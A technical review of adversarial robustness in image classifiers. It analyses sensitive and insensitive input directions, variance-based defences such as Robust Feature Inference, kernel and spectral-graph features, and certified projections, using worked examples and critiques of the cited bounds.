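Jetley and colleagues then projected each image onto a chosen set of directions and classified only that part. In many of the networks they tested, a fairly small number of the most curved directions was enough for most of the normal accuracy, while the same number of the flattest directions was of little use. The subspaces that supported accurate classification also contained most of the length of perturbations from three attacks. When the researchers confined DeepFool to subspaces with little class information, it needed much larger perturbations.

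Jetley and colleagues found that second derivatives were unnecessary. They stacked DeepFool perturbations, which follow the gradient of the class scores, and took the SVD of the resulting matrix. Ordering directions by singular value gave the same accuracy pattern as ordering them by curvature. This result supports the simpler method based on JᵀJ. It also let them extend the analysis to ImageNet classifiers, for which they had not computed curvature.

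They also tested what happens when a defender discards some of the directions. Shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again cut the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 57.75% to 55.80%. The share of existing DeepFool perturbations that changed the prediction fell from 100% to about 33%. But multiplying these perturbations by five raised the share to 94%, although as vectors they were still only about 1% as long as the images. An attack designed for the resized images worked as well as before, since the classifier was still sensitive to the remaining directions.

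A direction with no sensitivity is useless for both classification and attack. A direction's contribution to the output on ordinary images is roughly its sensitivity times the natural spread of the readings, while its contribution to an attack is its sensitivity times ε. A classifier could therefore rely on directions with a wide spread and low sensitivity, like direction A in the earlier example, and remain hard to attack. Jetley and colleagues found little sign of this in the classifiers they tested, all convolutional networks from 2018 or earlier. They conclude that suppressing sensitive directions must reduce accuracy, which is a fair prediction for a fixed network but does not rule out training one to use different directions.

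### Testing sensitive directions on people

Berardino and colleagues used the method to compare networks with human vision. For a single photograph, they computed the pixel changes that a layer responds to most and least, which they call eigen-distortions. The matrix JᵀJ is too large to store for a photograph, but its product with a vector is easy to compute. Repeatedly multiplying random noise by the matrix and rescaling the result to length one converges to the top eigenvector. Subtracting the top eigenvalue from every diagonal entry and repeating the process gives the bottom eigenvector.

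They did this for six photographs and six layers of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. Ten people saw each photograph with and without a distortion and chose the more distorted version. For each distortion, they used 120 trials to find the strength at which a person was right 75% of the time. If a layer resembles human vision, its least noticeable distortion should have to be much stronger than its most noticeable one for people to detect it equally well.

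The early layers predicted people's thresholds better than the late ones. In deeper layers, the distortions predicted to be most noticeable became easier for people to see, as they should, but in general so did those predicted to be least noticeable. The deep layers barely responded to some changes that people noticed easily, which is a local form of excessive invariance.

In another experiment, Berardino and colleagues trained several models to predict human ratings of distorted images. Predictions from a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with ratings held out from training, compared with 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early visual processing. But in tests with 19 people, the smaller model was substantially better at predicting the thresholds for detecting eigen-distortions. Derivatives can therefore reveal differences between models that a standard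 test set misses.

However, the test uses only the two extreme eigenvectors. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that two models with similar extremes will look alike on this test even if they differ in every direction in between. Six photographs are also a small sample.

### Directions the network ignores

In some networks, certain input directions have no effect on the output. A vision transformer first cuts an image into square patches and multiplies each patch by the same matrix. If a patch has more pixel values than the matrix has outputs, some changes to the patch must leave those outputs unchanged. These changes form the matrix's null space, and adding one to the patch, however strong, doesn't alter the prediction. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured the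 null space's dimension in several trained models. A patch of 32 by 32 colour pixels has 3,072 values, which the base-sized model turns into 768, leaving a null space of 2,304 dimensions. With 16-by-16 patches, the matrix has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, and the measured null space has only two dimensions.

The layers after this matrix are nonlinear, so Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to search for vectors that have almost no effect when added to the patch encodings of any image. They optimized for a small change in the output and a long vector. These vectors barely affected predictions on new images, but shuffling a vector's coordinates, which keeps its length but changes its direction, made it seriously damage predictions. The vectors are only approximately null, up to a limited length. Scaling one down reduced its effect at least in proportion, but this guarantee does not extend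 to scaling it up.

Liu and colleagues also retrained the models with these vectors added, to make them ignore larger versions. In a small vision transformer, this raised clean accuracy from 74.2% to 77.5% and robust accuracy against a one-step attack from 13.8% to 26.0%. Retraining with random noise reached 23.2% robust accuracy, so most of that gain did not depend on the null directions. Training on PGD attacks reached 39.4%. The null directions helped more on sketches of the same objects, where they raised accuracy from 14.3% to 25.7%, compared with 14.8% for random noise.

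*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that directions a network ignores may not be harmless. The researchers used 100 images to examine three models that describe images in words. They applied the SVD to individual weight matrices, which is the same as finding the eigenvectors of JᵀJ for a single linear step. Under attack, the models' activations tended to turn towards the directions that the next matrix shrinks most. The attack did the most damage to Qwen2.5-VL, the model with the largest share of nearly null directions, and the least to Gemma 3.

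This is consistent with the algebra, because adding a component along a null direction still doesn't change a linear step's output. But if an activation turns towards null directions while its length stays about the same, less of it lies along the directions that affect the output. Low sensitivity along a direction therefore shows that a small movement along it is harmless, but not that activations pointing that way are safe. The evidence linking null directions to damage comes from only three models, which also differ in design and training, so the link is a hypothesis to test on more models.

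### Where derivatives mislead

Like local sensitivity on an activation plateau, M does not capture sharp changes further out. Suppose a later neuron outputs zero until the reading along u exceeds 5 and then rises steeply. For inputs with readings below 5, the derivative along u is zero, so the direction looks ignored in M even if a reading of 6 would change the answer. One can check such a direction by moving the activations realistic distances along it and running the later layers.

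Averaging can also hide a direction that matters for only a few inputs. If the squared sensitivity along a direction is 100 for one input in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.01, so it ranks far below a direction whose squared sensitivity is always 1. This matters particularly in language models, where many features may be rarely active. Looking at the largest sensitivities along a direction, as well as the mean, would reveal some of these cases.

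Averaging J instead of JᵀJ loses even more information. Suppose the gradient of an output is (1, 3) for half of the inputs and (1, −3) for the other half. The average gradient is (1, 0), as if the second feature had no effect. The average of JᵀJ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which correctly shows that the output is more sensitive to the second feature.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, multiplies an activation by an averaged Jacobian to estimate which words the activation makes a language model more likely to produce. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that an averaged Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Its gain along a direction is the product of three factors: the typical size of the effect, its consistency across token positions, and its consistency across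 contexts. A direction whose effect depends strongly on context can therefore disappear from the average. This filtering may be useful for finding effects that hold in every context.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) used the averaged Jacobian, estimated from 1,000 prompts, to divide the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They kept the 1,536 directions with the largest singular values and called the other 768 "quiet", though they caution that these may still carry meaning or matter in some contexts. On one benchmark, simple classifiers identified concepts more accurately from the reduced activations than from the originals. Results on a second benchmark were more mixed.

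Finally, low sensitivity may mean that the network doesn't use a direction at all, as with the flat directions in Jetley and colleagues' classifiers. A direct test is to replace the reading with its average over the data and measure clean accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, the direction is probably unused, although another direction may carry the same information. If accuracy falls, the network relies on the direction despite the small derivative, which can happen when the reading varies widely. An output that changes by 0.1 per unit of a reading with a standard deviation of 50 typically varies by 5 because of that reading, while one that changes by 2 per unit of a reading with a standard deviation of 1 varies by only 2. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by an averaged Jacobian can account for almost any share of the variance in the activations, so the spread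 has to be measured on the data.

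## Finding directions from the variance of the features

The covariance of the features gives their natural spread along every direction. Derivatives measure how strongly the output responds to a small movement, but not how large that movement is relative to this spread. Several researchers have used the covariance to look for robust directions, arguing that an attack of fixed size does the least damage along directions where the features already vary widely.

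### Why low variance makes a direction fragile

When the features are the pixel values themselves, an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε can shift the reading along any direction by ε, which is ε/σ standard deviations if the readings have a standard deviation of σ. With a limit of 0.3, the attacker can move a reading with a standard deviation of 3 by a tenth of a standard deviation, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 by three standard deviations. Relative to the standard deviation, readings along the first principal direction are therefore the most stable, and those along the last are the least.

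Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, put this into a formula. For a linear feature a · x, with pixel covariance Σ and pixel values that average zero:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖a‖\* / √(aᵀΣa)

The square root is the standard deviation of the reading. The dual norm ‖a‖\* is the largest change in the reading that a perturbation of size one can cause. It equals the length of a under an ℓ2 limit and the sum of the absolute values of its entries under an ℓ∞ limit. The formula is simple because a perturbation δ adds a · δ to a linear reading whatever the image shows. The formula gives the same values as before for the two-class example.

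Under an ℓ∞ limit, the dual norm also varies between directions, so ranking directions by variance is no longer the same as ranking them by stability.

Goh plotted the usefulness and robustness of the principal directions of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. Directions that corresponded to fine patterns were both less useful and less robust, and none stood out as useful but fragile. He constructed a useful but fragile feature by adding many weak, fragile ones. Suppose 100 uncorrelated directions each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a usefulness of 0.05. Their sum, rescaled to a unit vector, still has a standard deviation of 0.1, but its usefulness is 0.5. An attack of size 0.1 reduces this by 0.1/0.1 = 1, so its robust usefulness is −0.5. Discarding all 100 directions removes a feature that is easy to attack, but it also removes much information that no single direction appears to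 carry.

### Two bell-shaped classes

The two-class example is a special case of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed mathematically. In this model, the two classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance Σ, so the best classifier for unaltered data uses the sign of x · Σ⁻¹μ.

One formula for the extra loss an attacker can cause penalizes the attacker for the length of the perturbation, with a constant C setting the size of the penalty. In this formula, a principal direction with variance v adds (Cv/(Cv − 1))² − 1 to the loss. If C is 20 and there are two directions with variances 1 and 0.1, the first adds 0.11 and the second adds 3. If both variances are 0.55, which gives the same total variance, together they add only 0.42. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction.

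They also worked out what the classifier learns when training includes attacks. It learns the true means but replaces each variance v with a larger value:

v/2 + t + √(tv + v²/4)

Here t grows with the size of the attack. The result holds for attacks below a certain size, and for a slightly simplified problem that approaches the real one as the number of dimensions grows.

Taking t = 0.05 as an illustration, the variance along A rises from 1 to 1.10, while the variance along B rises from 0.01 to 0.078. The weight on B falls from 10 times the weight on A to 1.4 times. We can then calculate the accuracy of three classifiers against an ℓ2 attack of 0.2:

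| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best for unaltered data | 92% | 50% |
| Enlarged variances | 87% | 78% |
| Direction A only | 84% | 79% |

Dropping B gives about the same robust accuracy as reducing its weight, but clean accuracy is three points lower. Even here, where variance identifies the fragile direction perfectly, removing that direction completely isn't clearly the best defence.

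### Robust Feature Inference

*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) applied the variance argument inside trained image classifiers. Its method, RFI, uses the principal directions of the penultimate layer's activations, z, and changes only the last layer's weights.

For a class with weight vector w, the paper defines the robustness of a feature map f as the average, over the data, of the minimum over perturbations δ of y(w · f(x + δ)), where y is a number that the class score should match. This is close to the robust usefulness of Ilyas and colleagues, except that f produces a vector, which the class's weights turn into a score. The candidate feature maps are projections f = Pz, which keep only the part of the activation z inside a chosen subspace.

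The exact minimum is hard to compute, so Singh and colleagues proved a lower bound:

robustness ≥ wᵀΣPw − εL‖w‖√(s² + wᵀΣw)

Here Σ is the feature covariance, ε is the ℓ2 limit on the input perturbation, and L is a Lipschitz constant, meaning that the activation vector never moves more than L times as far as the input. The proof assumes that the target equals the network's own class score plus random noise with variance at most s². It has three steps:

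1. Split the robustness into its value on unaltered data and the worst change an attack can cause.
2. On unaltered data, replace y with w · z plus noise. The noise averages to zero, and the average of (w · z)(w · Pz) is wᵀΣPw.
3. Under attack, the activation moves by at most εL, so the class score changes by at most εL‖w‖. Multiply this by the average size of y, which is at most √(s² + wᵀΣw).

The second term of the bound is the same for every projection, so maximizing the bound means maximizing wᵀΣPw. If P keeps k eigenvectors of Σ, this quantity is the sum of their scores:

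score of u = λ(w · u)²

where λ is the eigenvalue of u. A direction scores highly if its readings are large and the class gives it a large weight.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and compute Σ from the penultimate activations.
2. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ.
3. Start with an empty set of directions and take each class's weight vector from the last layer.
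4. Go through the classes one at a time.
5. Score every eigenvector for the current class.
6. Add the k highest-scoring eigenvectors to the set, unless they are already in it.
7. Stop when every class has added its directions.
8. Project every class's weight vector onto the space spanned by the set.
9. Classify new images with the projected weights.

Because step 8 happens only once, the defended network runs as fast as the original. All classes share one set of directions, so a direction that scores poorly for one class stays in the set if another class selects it. Singh and colleagues usually set k, the number of directions selected per class, to the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, each class selects ten directions, so the set holds between 10 and 100. They observed that the eigenvalues drop sharply after the first ten. They also cite neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's activations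 to gather around one mean per class late in training.

RFI does not subtract the mean activation when it computes Σ. If every input had a reading of 3 along some eigenvector, the eigenvalue would be 9 even though the readings never varied. A high score can therefore reflect a large constant reading, which cannot help tell images apart.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three principal directions whose readings average zero. The last column of the table shows how much the score for one class changes when an attack shifts the reading by 0.3.

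| Direction | Eigenvalue | Standard deviation | Class weight | RFI score | Change in class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.15 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.64 | 2.40 |

If an attack can move the activation vector by up to 0.3 in any direction, the largest change in the class score is 0.3 times the length of the weight vector, or about 2.42. With k = 2, RFI drops the third direction, which cuts the largest change by 86%, to 0.34. This lowers the summed score by about 16%, from 3.89 to 3.25, which is the trade that RFI is designed to make.

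### What the score leaves out

This choice is a good one, but the bound does not justify it. The bound's second term contains the length of the full weight vector, even when the projection has removed most of that vector. With no noise, the bound is −0.89 when all three directions are kept and −1.53 when the third is dropped. The bound is always highest when no directions are dropped, so k has to be chosen another way.

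We can fix this in the proof by replacing ‖w‖ in the second term with ‖Pw‖, because the projected class score depends only on Pw. The bound is then 2.59 for the first two directions, compared with −0.89 for all three and 1.95 for the first alone. Singh and colleagues obtain the same ‖Pw‖ term when they calculate the exact robustness for linear features and bell-shaped data.

Another weakness is that the score is identical to the direction's informativeness. Singh and colleagues define informativeness as the same average without an attack, and prove that it equals the sum of the scores. They present this as an advantage because it makes the most robust directions also the most informative. But the two rankings agree only because the attack term in the bound is the same for every choice of directions. If the weight on the third direction were 20 instead of 8, its score would be 4, the highest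 of the three, even though a shift of 0.3 along it would change the class score by 6. Ordinary training can produce such weights, since the best classifier for unaltered data divides by the variance. Under the version of the bound with ‖Pw‖, it would still be better to drop this direction.

Even the improved bound uses one Lipschitz constant, L, for all directions. Suppose an attack can shift the reading along the first direction by 4, because the earlier layers strongly amplify some pattern of pixel changes. The class score moves by 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, but the direction's RFI score is still 2.25, because its eigenvalue and weight haven't changed. The bound still holds because L must be large enough to allow the shift, but the larger L lowers the bound for every direction equally.

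Large variance at a hidden layer can even result from the same amplification that makes a reading easy to attack. Suppose the pixels had variance c in every direction and the layers before z were linear, with Jacobian K. The standard deviation along u would be √c‖Kᵀu‖ and the reachable shift would be ε‖Kᵀu‖, so the ratio of shift to standard deviation would be ε/√c for every u, however widely the eigenvalues of the feature covariance differed. Real pixels vary more in some directions than in others, so the feature covariance of a real network may carry some information about stability, but the only way to find out how much is to measure the reachable shift.

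The score also doesn't use the true labels, because the proof assumes that the network's output is correct apart from noise. If a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them, the directions that represent grass will score well.

### Keeping more than one direction

RFI considers only the eigenvectors of Σ. Singh and colleagues also searched over all subspaces of k dimensions. They found that the bound is highest for the top k eigenvectors of a matrix specific to each class:

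B = ½(wwᵀΣ + Σwwᵀ)

They describe this version as more robust in theory but slower to compute, because every class needs its own set of eigenvectors.

For k above 1, however, this version adds nothing. B is built from only two vectors, w and Σw, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

½(w · Σw ± ‖w‖‖Σw‖)

Unless w and Σw point the same way, one of these eigenvalues is positive and the other negative. The best subspace therefore contains the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue, and every further direction has an eigenvalue of zero. These further directions are at right angles to w, so they contribute nothing to the class score. Keeping 2 or 100 directions gives the same output as keeping one, as long as the subspace leaves out the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue.

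In the three-direction example, the best single direction is about (0.70, 0.23, 0.68), which mixes the most stable direction almost equally with the most fragile one. Its value of wᵀΣPw is 20.6, more than five times the original network's 3.89, partly because the projection inflates the class score by multiplying the first reading by 4.2 instead of 0.5. An attack of 0.3 can change the new class score by 1.80, compared with 0.34 under RFI. Relative to the standard deviation of each class score, however, the change is smaller for the new version, at 0.14 compared with 0.19 for RFI. Still, the new class score is quite different from the original, and the new version does not justify keeping ten directions per class.

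### Kernel features and the order of learning

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) had already connected large eigenvalues with robustness, using a different kind of feature. The neural tangent kernel of two images is the dot product of two vectors, each containing the derivatives of the network's output for one image with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a small training step on one image changes the output for the other. In an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps, the kernel stays constant, and there is an exact formula for the trained network's output.

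For n training images, the kernel values form an n × n matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ. Tsilivis and Kempe split the trained network's output into n kernel features:

fᵢ(x) = (k(x) · vᵢ)(vᵢ · Y) / λᵢ

Here k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each training image, and Y contains the labels. This is the same kind of split as in RFI, with the vector of derivatives in place of the activation vector. Each kernel feature is the component of the derivative vector along one principal direction, multiplied by the output's weight on that direction.

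Tsilivis and Kempe treated each kernel feature as a classifier and measured its accuracy on new images, with and without an attack on that feature. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and the first few looked similar across seven network designs. One seemed to respond to an image's dominant colour and another to horizontal edges. Many others among the first 100 were useful but not robust, and looked like noise. The attack took only one step, so fewer features would probably withstand a stronger one.

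Singh and colleagues later proved that an attack can shift a kernel feature by at most an amount inversely proportional to its eigenvalue λᵢ. This supports the claim that features with large eigenvalues are stable, but it does not show that features with small eigenvalues are fragile, because the true shift may be far below the upper limit.

Both papers link robustness to the order in which a network learns. If the features stay fixed and only the last layer's weights change, the calculation is simple. After T steps of gradient descent from zero, with step size η and squared error as the loss, the weight along a principal direction has reached this fraction of its final value:

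1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ

The superscript T is the number of steps. In the three-direction example, with a step size of 0.1, ten steps bring the first weight to almost 100% of its final value, the second to 65% and the third to 1%. Stopping there would limit the change from an attack of 0.3 to about 0.25, compared with 2.42 after full training. Singh and colleagues suggest that stopping early could have a similar effect to RFI.

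The formula includes the eigenvalue but not the reachable shift, so the network would still learn the first reading's direction first even if an attack could shift that reading by 4. Singh and colleagues add that directions learned early are robust only if they line up with the true signal. The features of most practical networks also change during training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that when they trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks, the kernel changed faster than in ordinary training, then settled earlier. It also had more of its weight on the 20 largest eigenvalues.

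They also tried defending an ordinary network by keeping only its robust kernel features. In general, they could not get useful accuracy this way without losing robustness, and they concluded that training against attacks is necessary. RFI's results are compatible with this conclusion, since its average gain of about two points of robust accuracy is for networks already trained against attacks.

### Where attacks fall among the principal directions

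In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) measured how adversarial perturbations divide among the principal directions of the input images. He used three classifiers of varying accuracy for each of four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. For 10,000 images per classifier, he used DeepFool to find a perturbation that moves the image to a nearby point on the decision boundary, then split it into components along the principal directions. He scaled each perturbation so that its largest component was 1, then summed the sizes of the components along each direction over all images.

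In every case, most of the total lay outside the leading directions that together explain about 70% of the variance in the images. This agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that classifiers are highly sensitive to patterns along which natural images vary little. But the total alone is weak evidence, because if only ten of 3,072 directions explained most of the variance, random noise would also lie almost entirely outside them. It would be fairer to compare the share per direction, or to compare the total with that of random noise.

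The variance argument also does not imply that the direction with the least variance should get the largest share. For a linear classifier under an ℓ2 limit, the shortest perturbation that changes the class is parallel to the weight vector, so its components are proportional to the weights, whatever the variances. In the three-direction example, Mouton's measure would give shares of 5%, 11% and 84%. If the weight on the third direction were zero, its share would be zero, although its readings would be just as fragile. A plot of perturbation shares against variance therefore mostly shows which low-variance directions the classifier uses.

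Mouton's other experiments give better support for the value of high-variance directions. When he let DeepFool move images only along the leading principal directions, the changes needed to reach the decision boundary became clearly visible. Some blacked out parts of the object or changed its colour, whereas the unrestricted perturbations were imperceptible. Distances to the boundary along these directions also predicted a network's accuracy on new images better than unrestricted distances did.

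He also describes an imaginary dataset in which this would fail. One feature separates the classes perfectly, with values of 1 and −1, while all the others are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The leading principal direction then consists almost entirely of noise, so ranking directions by eigenvalue alone would put noise first. RFI's score would avoid this if the classifier ignored the noise, because the weight along that direction would be near zero.

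These measurements concern pixels, so they do not test RFI's assumption about hidden features. Testing it would require attacking the images, recording how far the penultimate-layer activations shift along each principal direction, and dividing each shift by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. If these normalized shifts were smallest along the leading directions, large eigenvalues would indicate stability as well as informativeness.

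## Constructing subspaces with a proven bound

Neither a large eigenvalue nor a failed attack proves that a reading is stable. Some researchers have constructed features with a proven upper bound on how far any attack of a given size can shift the reading. RFI's lower bound is also proven, but it uses a single Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't distinguish stable directions from unstable ones. Bounds for particular features need stronger assumptions about the data or a simpler function of the input.

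### Features from a graph of the data

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, ignored class labels and looked for any function that varies across a dataset but barely changes under attack. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a distance T and link every pair of data points that are at most T apart.
2. Write down the graph's Laplacian matrix L. Its diagonal holds the number of links at each point, and its other entries are −1 for linked pairs and 0 for the rest.
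3. Compute the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, and use its i-th entry as the feature's value for data point i.

For any list of values v, the quantity vᵀLv is the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all linked pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of L is zero, and its eigenvector gives every point the same value, so it is useless as a feature. The second eigenvector minimizes the sum among lists with unit norm and mean zero, so it gives nearby points similar values but still varies across the dataset. The resulting feature is a nonlinear function of the input rather than a direction in a layer's feature space, but its values can be used in the same way as readings.

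Suppose an attacker moves every point by up to ε. The distance between two points then changes by at most 2ε, so the new graph has all the links of a graph with threshold T − 2ε and no links beyond those of a graph with threshold T + 2ε. Let λ⁻ and λ⁺ be the eigenvalues of these two graphs, and let F and F′ be the feature's values before and after the attack. Garg and colleagues proved that, after flipping the sign of F′ if necessary:

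‖F − F′‖ ≤ 2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻))

The feature is stable if the gap between λ₂ and λ₃ is large and λ₂ barely changes when the threshold moves by 2ε.

The proof uses the fact that adding links never lowers vᵀLv. For the second eigenvector of the attacked graph, vᵀLv is therefore at most λ₂⁺ on the graph with the fewest links. Any part of this eigenvector at right angles to that graph's second eigenvector adds at least λ₃⁻ to the value per unit of squared length. If λ₃⁻ is large, that part must be small, so the two eigenvectors are close. The same argument applies to the original graph, and adding the two distances gives the bound.

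Garg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two clusters, where points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, the thresholds in the theorem are 4ε and 8ε. Both graphs then link every pair within a cluster and no pair across clusters, so both values of λ₂ are zero and the bound is zero. If the clusters have equal sizes, the feature is 1/√n on one cluster and −1/√n on the other, and the attack cannot change it.

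The bound is still useful if this arrangement has a small flaw. If each cluster has 100 points and one pair from different clusters is only 7ε apart, then λ₂⁺ is at most 0.02 and λ₃⁻ is 100, which gives a bound of about 0.04. The feature's values are about ±0.07, so no point's value can change sign. If every pair across the clusters were 7ε apart, the bound would be 4, which guarantees nothing because two unit vectors never differ by more than √2 once their signs are matched.

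The method can also separate some classes that simpler methods cannot. In many dimensions, random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly all about r√2 apart. If one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre, linking points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2 connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. An attack of up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres almost never changes this. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails here because outer points are usually closer to inner points than to each other.

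The evidence from real images is weaker. Garg and colleagues used 20 eigenvectors as features for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Under large perturbations, this classifier was more accurate than a small network trained on PGD attacks. But the perturbations were designed to fool that network. The researchers reused them on the linear classifier because computing gradients through the eigenvectors takes a lot of computation. An attack designed for the linear classifier might reduce its accuracy much more. In another test, they trained networks on each of the 45 pairs of digits and compared the theoretical bound with the networks' error under attack. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier.

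They also proved a partial converse. If any function of the dataset withstands attacks of size ε, then a graph feature withstands attacks of size ε/6, though its output may change more, by an amount that depends on the graph. For some datasets, unstable graph features would therefore show that no robust feature exists. This result requires data points to be closer together than the attack size, which in practice would often take an enormous dataset.

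### Projections with a small infinity-to-2 norm

A linear projection of the input has a simpler guarantee. Suppose a classifier replaces each image x with Πx, the part of x inside a chosen subspace, before doing anything else. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, measured the subspace's vulnerability by its infinity-to-2 norm:

‖Π‖∞→2 = maximum of ‖Πδ‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1

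Because the projection is linear, a perturbation δ moves Πx by Πδ for any image x. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can therefore move the projected image by up to ε‖Π‖∞→2. Under an ℓ2 limit, the corresponding norm is 1 for every subspace, so it can't be used to choose between them.

As in Goh's formula, the reachable shift along a single unit direction is ε times the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The infinity-to-2 norm is the largest such sum for any unit vector in the subspace. A one-pixel direction has a norm of 1, while a direction spread evenly over n pixels has n entries of 1/√n and therefore a norm of √n. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values, so a direction spread evenly over it has a norm of 32.

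Sparse directions, which have only a few sizeable entries, therefore help keep the norm small. The norm also depends on how the directions combine, because the attacker can shift several readings at once. A subspace made of 200 single pixels has a norm of √200, or about 14, the lowest possible for 200 dimensions. But 200 pixels would show very little of a photograph, so the subspace must also preserve most of the variation in the data.

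Awasthi and colleagues looked for the projection that loses the least of the data among those whose norm is below a set limit. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable, but they proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a projection whose error and norm are both within constant factors of the best possible. That algorithm is still too slow for practical use.

The norm measures absolute shifts and doesn't account for how much the readings naturally vary. Suppose the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the brightness of a single pixel has one of 0.25. Raising every pixel by 8/255 shifts the average by about 0.31 standard deviations and the single pixel by about 0.13. The evenly spread direction (the average) is still less stable, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 32. A search based on this norm can therefore reject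 directions that are fairly stable relative to the spread of their readings.

### From an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ certificate

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the classification of a given input. Randomized smoothing, a common way to obtain one, adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below:

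(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64. Since p and q are estimated from random samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

A perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by ε has an ℓ2 norm of 55.4ε, so the ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of only about 0.012 per value. A projection Π improves this figure because the classifier receives only Πx. A perturbation δ then has the same effect as Πδ, whose ℓ2 norm is at most ε‖Π‖∞→2. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by ‖Π‖∞→2 therefore gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. If ‖Π‖∞→2 is 30.22, the certificate would cover changes of about 0.021 per value.

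In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) achieved that norm on CIFAR-10, and 29.97 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar photographs. Their method combines ordinary principal directions with sparse ones, which other researchers have also tried as a practical defence. It keeps 200 dimensions per colour channel, or 600 in total, for which the lowest possible norm is about 24.5. To certify a projection, they used an algorithm that always returns a value at or above its true norm, because a direct search could miss the worst perturbation and make the certificate too generous.

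Certified ℓ∞ accuracy was higher with the projection than without it across a range of training settings. However, the ℓ∞ limit applies to the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, rather than to pixels. Brightening every pixel in a channel by ε changes one coefficient by 32ε, far more than the ε allowed. The certificates therefore don't cover the usual attack on CIFAR-10, which changes each pixel by up to 8/255. The 2020 paper defends limiting coefficients by showing that people can see large changes to a single coefficient even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09.

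The same projection method also improved ordinary ℓ2 certificates. Noise confined to a subspace has a smaller total length, so a classifier can tolerate more of it in each direction. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier and an earlier one both had about 35% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, but the new classifier had about 65% clean accuracy, compared with 50% for the earlier one. The earlier classifier did better at very small radii, as expected when the projection discards part of each image.

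### Verifying a network along chosen directions

The reachable shift is much harder to bound at a hidden layer because of the nonlinear layers before it. An alternative is verification software, which tries to prove that no input in a given region changes a trained network's output. Most verifiers handle perturbations that change each input value independently, and Duong, Le and colleagues, in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, describe coordinated changes as a significant gap. Moving an image along a principal direction is a coordinated change, since many pixels move in fixed proportions.

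*Network robustness to PCA perturbations* reported that verified neighbourhoods along principal components were 1.8 times larger on average. A larger neighbourhood is expected when an analyst chooses directions that the network withstands well. In the earlier example with output 5a + 0.1b, the neighbourhood along b would be 50 times as large as the one along a. The proof is useful if real perturbations follow the chosen directions, but an attacker can use others.

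Building the restriction into the classifier avoids this problem. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) puts a projection onto k principal components in front of a classifier, so the verifier only has to examine a k-dimensional space. A proof for radius δ in that space implies a proof for radius δ/√n in the full n-dimensional input. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the radius shrinks by a factor of 28. The proof covers every pixel perturbation within the smaller radius because the classifier discards everything outside the k components. The factor √n applies to a direction spread evenly over all the pixels, so sparser components would allow a better bound.

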